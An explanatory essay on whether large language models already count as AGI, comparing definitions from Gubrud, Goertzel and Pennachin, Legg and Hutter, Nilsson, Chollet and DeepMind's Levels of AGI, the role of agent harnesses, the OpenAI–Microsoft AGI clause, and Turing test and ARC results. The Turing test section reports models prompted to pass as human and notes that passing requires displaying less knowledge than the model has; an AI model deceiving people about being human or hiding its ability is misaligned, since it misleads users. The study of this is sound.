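# Are large language models already general intelligence? Changing definitions of AGI, agent harnesses and comparisons with ordinary adults

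## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. For most of the term's history, such a machine was a distant goal. Some researchers and company leaders now say that the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are already AGI. Others reply that these systems lack abilities that ordinary adults have, or that those making the claim have lowered the standard.

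The two sides of this debate often mean different things by "AGI". When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI's president announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they gave no definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper adds that no generally accepted test exists. Whether they were right depends on what counts as AGI, which the term itself leaves open.

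### The model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function

$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V})$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all tokens. The function takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. Essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs all come out this way, one token at a time.

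The $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to maths problems or answers that people prefer. Many recent models also learn during post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call reasoning.

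Once training ends, the weights stop changing. Everyone using a given version uses the same weights, and nothing they type alters them. If the developer trains the model further, the result is a new version. People change as they work, as a bookkeeper does over a month at a firm. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", meaning from the text they are given at the time.

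A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. It can use only that text and its weights. If someone pastes in the rules of a card game invented that morning, the model can play by them, but it can't after restarting with an empty window.

### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Even a simple chatbot needs software that sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, and a person still reads each answer and decides what to ask or do next. In an agent, software takes over much of that person's role. If the task is to check a bill, the model may produce a request to open the file of invoices. The model can't open the file itself, so the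 surrounding program opens it, adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. This process repeats until the job is finished or the program stops it.

That surrounding program is the harness. It supplies instructions, runs tools, stores notes and determines what text the model receives at each step. Many people also call it a scaffold, although Hugging Face reserves that word for the instructions and tool descriptions and uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop. The popular formula is agent = model + harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes an agent as $H[M]$, a harness $H$ applied to a model $M$, and treats the environment, such as the files the agent works on, and the criteria for success as separate from the agent. Chatbots have become more like agents, and Liu counts the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude as harnesses because they come with web search,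 code execution and stored memory. Most people who have used an LLM have therefore never used the bare model.

### Breadth and depth

General systems are traditionally contrasted with narrow ones, such as a chess program that can beat every human but can't write a letter. A general system handles many different kinds of task, though not necessarily well. People arguing about AGI often confuse how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

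*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by their performance, measured against people, and by their generality. It rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, very high on performance but classes it as narrow. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and puts it at the "Emerging" level, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.

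Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the earlier two-column scheme makes generality a yes-or-no property. Levels seem better, because a system that could do most office work but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job would fit badly under either "narrow" or "general".

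Exceptional ability in one field doesn't establish general ability. In November 2026 L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found it working with the company's model Claude and, Liu reports, released it in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. No ordinary adult could find such a proof, but whether the same system can do the many other things ordinary adults do is a separate question. Under the rating rule of Morris and colleagues, a "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and superhuman scores on a few tasks don't make up for falling short on the rest.

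### Three choices

Anyone who answers "Is it AGI?" has to decide what AGI requires, what exactly to evaluate, and which people to compare it with. Deciding one of these doesn't determine the others.

Definitions of AGI differ in what they require and how much of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that generality is the key property and that the LLMs of the day already had it. Morris and colleagues replied that generality must come with performance, so a model that can do mathematics but is often wrong does not yet qualify. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The same model could meet the first of these standards and fail the last, even if everyone agreed on what it can do. Even a careful definition can leave questions open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*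 (2026), which offers a procedure for judging AGI claims, credits the Google DeepMind levels with being explicit about generality and autonomy, but finds that they need more detail on how human percentiles map to levels and lack a set procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests later.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about a model or a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats a model as the engine, and a system as one or more models combined with other components. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited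 to a model then depends on the harness around it, as though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also make a test invalid. For example, a quiz on historical events no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model, with unchanged weights, scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning available between steps.

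The answer also depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The two groups may score similarly on everyday reading, but their scores would be very far apart on preparing a company's tax return. The two papers share three authors, which suggests how unsettled the choice of comparison group is.

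### A month of bookkeeping

Suppose a furniture maker with twelve employees hands its March accounts to an LLM. There are 300 invoices to enter, a payroll to run and a bank statement to reconcile before the books close. (The firm and its figures are invented.)

On its own, the model answers bookkeeping questions well, but it never gets the books done because it cannot open the ledger and has no record of its work from one day to the next. Inside a harness with access to the ledger, a calculator and a file of notes, the same model closes the month on time, but it books a customer's deposit as income and enters one refund twice. Most ordinary adults given the same software and invoices do worse, though most working bookkeepers make neither mistake.

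| What the definition requires | What is on trial | Compared with | Verdict on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job as well as the median person | Model with harness | Ordinary adults | Pass |
| Doing the job as well as the median person | Model with harness | Working bookkeepers | Fail |
| Doing the job as well as the median person | Bare model | Ordinary adults | Fail |
| The same, plus lasting learning in the weights | Model with harness | Ordinary adults | Fail |

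Each lower row changes one entry in the top row, and each change reverses the verdict. The last row fails because the weights are the same in April as in March, whatever the notes file contains. Changing the definition can also turn a fail into a pass. If breadth alone is enough, even the bare model passes, since bookkeeping is only one of many subjects it can handle at some level. The furniture maker's accounts are the same in every case. A month of accounts is still only one task, so a claim about general intelligence would need similar results across a wide range of work.

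Real tests of this kind tend to use professionals as the standard. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a test for which more than 40 accounting professionals, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote and solved tasks set in fictional companies at month-end. An older test, AccountingBench, used a year of financial data from a real software company and took a certified accountant's books as the baseline. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. The test did not include an ordinary adult, who might have been much less accurate.

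### Consciousness, moral status and superintelligence

In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Whether a machine is generally intelligent, whether it is superintelligent and whether it is conscious are separate questions.

A system is conscious if it has any experience. Some older ideas tied machine intelligence to having a mind. The philosopher John Searle, for example, used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer would be a mind. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed way to determine whether a machine is conscious. They define AGI by what a system can do, so a machine with no inner life could qualify.

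A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that someone could wrong it by mistreating it. Competence is a poor guide to moral status. A newborn baby would fail every test of general intelligence, but hardly anyone concludes that its interests don't matter.

Superintelligence means ability well beyond the human level. Early AGI researchers expected machines to reach it eventually, since, as Ben Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." But AGI does not require superintelligence, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains in summarising an argument by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into tiers and place revolutionary scientific breakthroughs in the superhuman tier, which few humans reach. If a machine had to make such breakthroughs to count as generally intelligent, almost no human would qualify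 by the same standard.

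## How has AGI been defined since the term was coined?

### A term invented twice

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. Gubrud feared that countries with self-replicating factories and advanced AI could build enormous arsenals within days, and that each would then be tempted to strike first. Fully automatic production would need machines to do the thinking that engineers, managers and officers do now. Gubrud therefore defined advanced AGI as AI that at least equals the human brain in speed and complexity, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. These systems do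 not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they can replace human brains in such tasks.

Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes it sound more like a statement about human abilities in general and less like a list of jobs.

The term became popular through a separate coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends in "2002 or so" to ask for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later. Goertzel had doubts about the new name too,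 since no real system can be completely general.

Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. In the passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, the book describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". They can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. Self-understanding was a new requirement, because Gubrud's definition had required only the abilities needed for the job.

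In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI in more detail. An AGI should solve problems without being restricted to one domain, "in the same sense that a human can". It should learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem as it gains experience with them. They don't say how good it must be, or which humans it must match. It doesn't need a human-like body, so they treat passing the Turing test, in which a program imitates a person in typed conversation, as sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. A program without a body shouldn't be expected to talk convincingly about having the flu.

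### A formula without humans in it

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for any system, including dogs, robots and chatbots. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only rank people against other people. After reviewing definitions by psychologists and other experts, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

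In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The agent's score over all such environments is

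$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
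- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

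As an example with invented numbers, suppose there were only two environments, a simple guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 20. The guessing game has a weight of 1/8 and chess about one in a million. A program that plays perfect chess but earns no reward in the guessing game scores about 0.000001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the guessing game and loses every game of chess scores 0.0625. Legg and Hutter make the same comparison with real programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded and usually repeats the best one.

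The agent $\pi$ is a fixed rule, but it can still learn because the history it receives keeps getting longer. A language model has the same form, since it takes in text and outputs probabilities. Frozen weights therefore don't disqualify a model under this definition, though a limited context window lowers its score wherever success depends on remembering a long history.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this as the main drawback. $\Upsilon$ is also hard to use for deciding whether a machine is AGI. It can in principle rank two agents, but it specifies neither a human score nor a score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent.

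The formula also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does as well as possible on this kind of measure, but it would need infinite computing power. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that AIXI is not intelligent at all under that definition. Wang and AIXI's defenders agree about what AIXI can do and differ only on whether that counts as intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel suggested keeping both ideas and calling Wang's "efficient intelligence". A program that scores 500 on some machine IQ test using 5,000 computers would then rank higher on intelligence than a program that scores 100 using one computer, but lower on efficient intelligence.

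### Jobs as the test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" for "human-level AI", a term others have treated as another name for AGI. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Many of the jobs Nilsson had in mind require physical work. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces a sample that includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and small engine repairer. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and replied that "humans do all of those things."

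*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts the employment test as a working definition but concedes that it is a bit unfair, since humans do these jobs collectively and probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of them. It defends the test on the grounds that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams if they spent a lifetime training for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train itself much faster. This makes the ability to learn a job the real requirement, with the exams as evidence for it. MIRI also notes that Nilsson changed the test so that it measures whether machines could do the jobs, whether or not employers have handed them over. Otherwise the result would depend on wages, customs and which occupations had survived, and Nilsson gives making buggy whips as an example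 of one that hadn't.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson required only acceptable performance, whereas the Charter requires systems to outperform humans, though not at all work. The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of occupations, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. A system that did all office work but nothing physical might meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours. The comparison group is also vague, because "humans" could mean average workers in each job or the best ones.

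Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition of AGI as a system able to perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. A company could meet this definition years before it met the Charter's, because "cognitive" excludes physical jobs such as roofer's helper, and "as well as" requires the system only to match people rather than outperform them.

### Learning instead of skill

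A system can do many tasks without being able to learn new ones. MIRI gives the example of a "Kludge AI", which combines the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, which is also roughly true of individual people. MIRI still doesn't consider it generally intelligent, because it might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or apply what it learned in one field to another. Adding more programs would let it do more tasks but wouldn't fix this.

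François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a definition around this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differed from anything it had met. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. If two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, Chollet's measure puts the first far ahead, even though a test of skill would rank them equal.

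Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed a later interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that kept its reasoning. According to the AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. That measures efficiency only during the test, but Chollet's definition also takes into account the knowledge and training a system has beforehand, and language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

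Legg and Hutter had considered the same problem by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would avoid. They concluded that solving a hard problem immediately depends more on experience than on intelligence, and that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Employers tend to need the adult's experience, which is one reason definitions based on work differ from definitions based on learning.

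### A grid instead of a finish line

In 2023 Legg, by then a co-founder of DeepMind, published *Levels of AGI* with Morris and colleagues. The paper replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates performance and generality separately. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are from the 2023 paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
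|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
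| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Deep Blue is near the top of the grid's narrow column, although Legg and Hutter had ranked it below a program that could barely learn. Both placements are reasonable, because the grid rates skill and breadth separately, while their formula combines the two in one number.

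Morris and colleagues deliberately left physical tasks out of their measure of generality, though they regard physical ability as a useful addition. They also chose not to require deployment, because their grid rates what a system could do, much as Nilsson's amended test does. They put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. A system could therefore qualify as a Competent AGI even if it only answered questions for a person who made every decision. The same system would not meet the Charter's definition, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

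Even Level 1 of the grid's general column is called "Emerging AGI", so asking which level a system has reached is more useful than asking whether it is AGI. People can cite the paper both for and against the claim that ChatGPT was AGI in 2023. Later proposals have tried to specify more exactly which humans AI should be compared with. For example, a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

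### AGI in a contract

For several years a definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and in July of that year OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that this phrase reflected an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The announcement did not state this condition explicitly. OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was the one in its Charter, which gives no procedure for deciding when a system has met it.

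Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The definition mattered to both companies because OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could gain if OpenAI never declared it.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. According to TechCrunch's summary, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents OpenAI had given to investors. Neither company had disclosed the agreement, and their announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 contain no profit figure, so the threshold rests on press reports. Accountants could check whether it had been met,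 but profit is a strange measure of intelligence because it depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on what a system can do.

The companies changed the procedure on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced, in a joint statement with Microsoft, that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. The statement doesn't name the panel's members or tell them what definition to use, but it does set out what depended on their verdict:

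- OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

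Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology. In a further joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it remained the same, but they did not give the definition.

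Two months later, most of the remaining consequences disappeared. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026 that its revenue-sharing payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement never uses the term AGI, but Willison and The Verge both take it to mean that the clause no longer applies.

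They are right about the payments and the exclusive rights, which now have fixed terms or no longer exist. The announcement does not mention the separate rights to research methods, so a panel verdict might still end those before 2030. Either way, the largest sums had stopped depending on the term "AGI" by September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there."

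Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite the profit threshold as evidence that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. The contract is strong evidence for the economic half of this claim, but the claim doesn't fit every definition in the term's history. Gubrud was arguing for arms control, and Legg and Hutter's formula would be no use for selling a product because nobody can compute it. Still, a company that announces AGI is usually choosing its own definition, so readers have good reason to ask which one it is using.

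### The definitions side by side

| Definition | The bar | What it measures | Autonomy required? | Body required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Rivals or surpasses the human brain; usable in nearly any industrial or military operation | Ability to replace human brains at work | Not stated | Not stated, though some tasks involve controlling machinery |
| Nilsson (2005) | Acceptable performance in the jobs people do | Share of jobs that machines could do | Implied, since the test covers whole jobs | Yes, for many jobs |
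| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Broad problem-solving, roughly as in humans; no set level | Problem-solving and learning | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | None; a scale with no human mark | Expected reward across all computable environments | The agent chooses its own actions | No |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Economic output | Yes, "highly autonomous" | Not stated |
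| Chollet (2019) | No pass mark | Efficiency in learning new skills | No | No |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Percentiles of skilled adults; the 50th for "Competent" | Skill at cognitive tasks, including learning | No; rated separately | No |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract, as reported (2023) | About $100 billion | Ability to generate profit | No | No |

If a system did every kind of desk work as well as the median skilled adult, learned new desk jobs equally well, and started only when given a task, it would be a Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid. It would fall well short of fully passing Nilsson's test because it couldn't wash dishes or repair engines. It would fail the Charter's definition because it wouldn't outperform people. Whether it met the reported contract threshold would depend on the market. If five companies sold equally good systems, competition might keep each company's profits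 far below $100 billion. A narrow program that designed very lucrative drugs could meet that threshold and fail every other definition that sets one.

People could agree on all of this system's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI. New facts would not settle the disagreement, because a fact that counts under one definition can be irrelevant under another. A capable robot body would greatly improve the system's performance on Nilsson's test but would not change its place on the DeepMind grid. If its competitors went bankrupt, the system might qualify as AGI under the contract without having changed at all.

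## Have the goalposts moved, and what does that do to forecasts?

A system can become AGI without changing if people loosen the definition, and it can improve enormously without getting closer to AGI if they tighten the definition just as fast. Each side of the AGI debate accuses the other of changing the definition.

### Two opposite complaints

The older complaint is that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence, a pattern researchers now call the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, many critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a version of that line famous in *Gödel, Escher,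 Bach* (1979).

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes a friend who suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The article lists chess among the abilities that people stopped counting as signs of intelligence once machines had them.

Chess is a less clear example of moving the goalposts than it seems. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without being able to hold a conversation. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a program could play it at that level without being generally intelligent.

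Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years. More recently, they say, some people have weakened the term by equating AGI with high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They note that commercial incentives to weaken it grew over the same period.

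### Telling a correction from an excuse

Changing a standard isn't dishonest in itself. If a licensing office finds that many people who pass its written exam can't drive, it can reasonably add a road test. It would be moving the goalposts if it had promised a licence to everyone who passed the written exam, found that those people drove well, and then added the road test to avoid giving them licences.

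Three questions separate the two cases, and they work for AI tests too:

- Did people offer the test as sufficient for general intelligence, or only as a proxy, meaning an indirect sign of it?
- Did the systems that passed also have the other abilities that people expected to come with a pass?
- Did critics name the harder test before any system passed the old one?

Critics are justified in changing the test if the old one was a proxy that failed to predict the other abilities, and if they had asked for the new one all along. Hofstadter expected a program that could win at chess to have general ability too, but the program that won didn't. That is enough reason to drop chess as a test, even if no one had a replacement ready.

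### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The machine would have to cope with questions on almost any subject people can discuss in writing.

Jones and Bergen played this game with modern language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had five minutes to decide which was which. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

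The models received one of two prompts. The short prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

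| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who were only guessing would pick the model as the human 50% of the time. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than that. The persona raised the model's rate from 36% to 73% without any change to its weights.

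Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style, such as a typo. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked as human the witness that didn't know something "any AI should know". A language model therefore has to display less knowledge than it has in order to pass.

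Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They report that three systems reached at least 50%. Only two did so in the five-minute games, so the third must have done so in the longer ones.

According to Scientific American, GPT-4.5's Turing test pass barely made the news. Some people refused to count it at all, including the writer of an Effective Altruism Forum post about the result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a reported pass by a specially prompted model shows only that people can optimise AI for "a very simple version" of the test, one that human judges do badly at. It adds that Turing set no strict pass mark, and that later writers often let a machine pass if no more than about two-thirds of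 judges identify it. By that standard, even GPT-4.5 with the short prompt passed, since interrogators identified it in 64% of games. Speech seems harder to fake than text, since human judges in the spoken version of the test in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly.

Some people had said that passing the Turing test would be enough to show AGI, including Pennachin and Goertzel in their 2007 book. Anyone who still holds that view, and accepts a five-minute game as the test, should say that AGI arrived with GPT-4.5. But the results are a good reason to give up that view. With the short prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, a program that looks for keywords and turns the user's statements into questions. GPT-4o can write working software, while ELIZA can't follow a conversation, so a test that doesn't distinguish them isn't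 measuring intelligence.

The doubts were also on record before any model passed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" when GPT-4's best prompt had reached 49.7% in a simpler version, against 66% for human participants. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had been asking about a tougher two-hour version since 2020. Dropping the five-minute test was therefore a correction. Tests proposed after the pass deserve more suspicion. One is the "Turing-AGI Test". *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published at the start of 2026, proposed it on the grounds that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI. It may well be a better test, but its timing leaves it open to the charge of moving the goalposts.

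### Three versions of ARC

François Chollet's ARC puzzles have gone through three versions in seven years, which can look like moving the goalposts. Two people who took the private part of version 1 scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another part of version 1 in December 2024, using a great deal of computing. Version 2 followed in early 2025, with the same coloured grids but more complicated rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on version 2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with a harness that kept revising its answers.

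Version 3 replaced the grids with small games without instructions. At its launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it using a harness that kept its reasoning.

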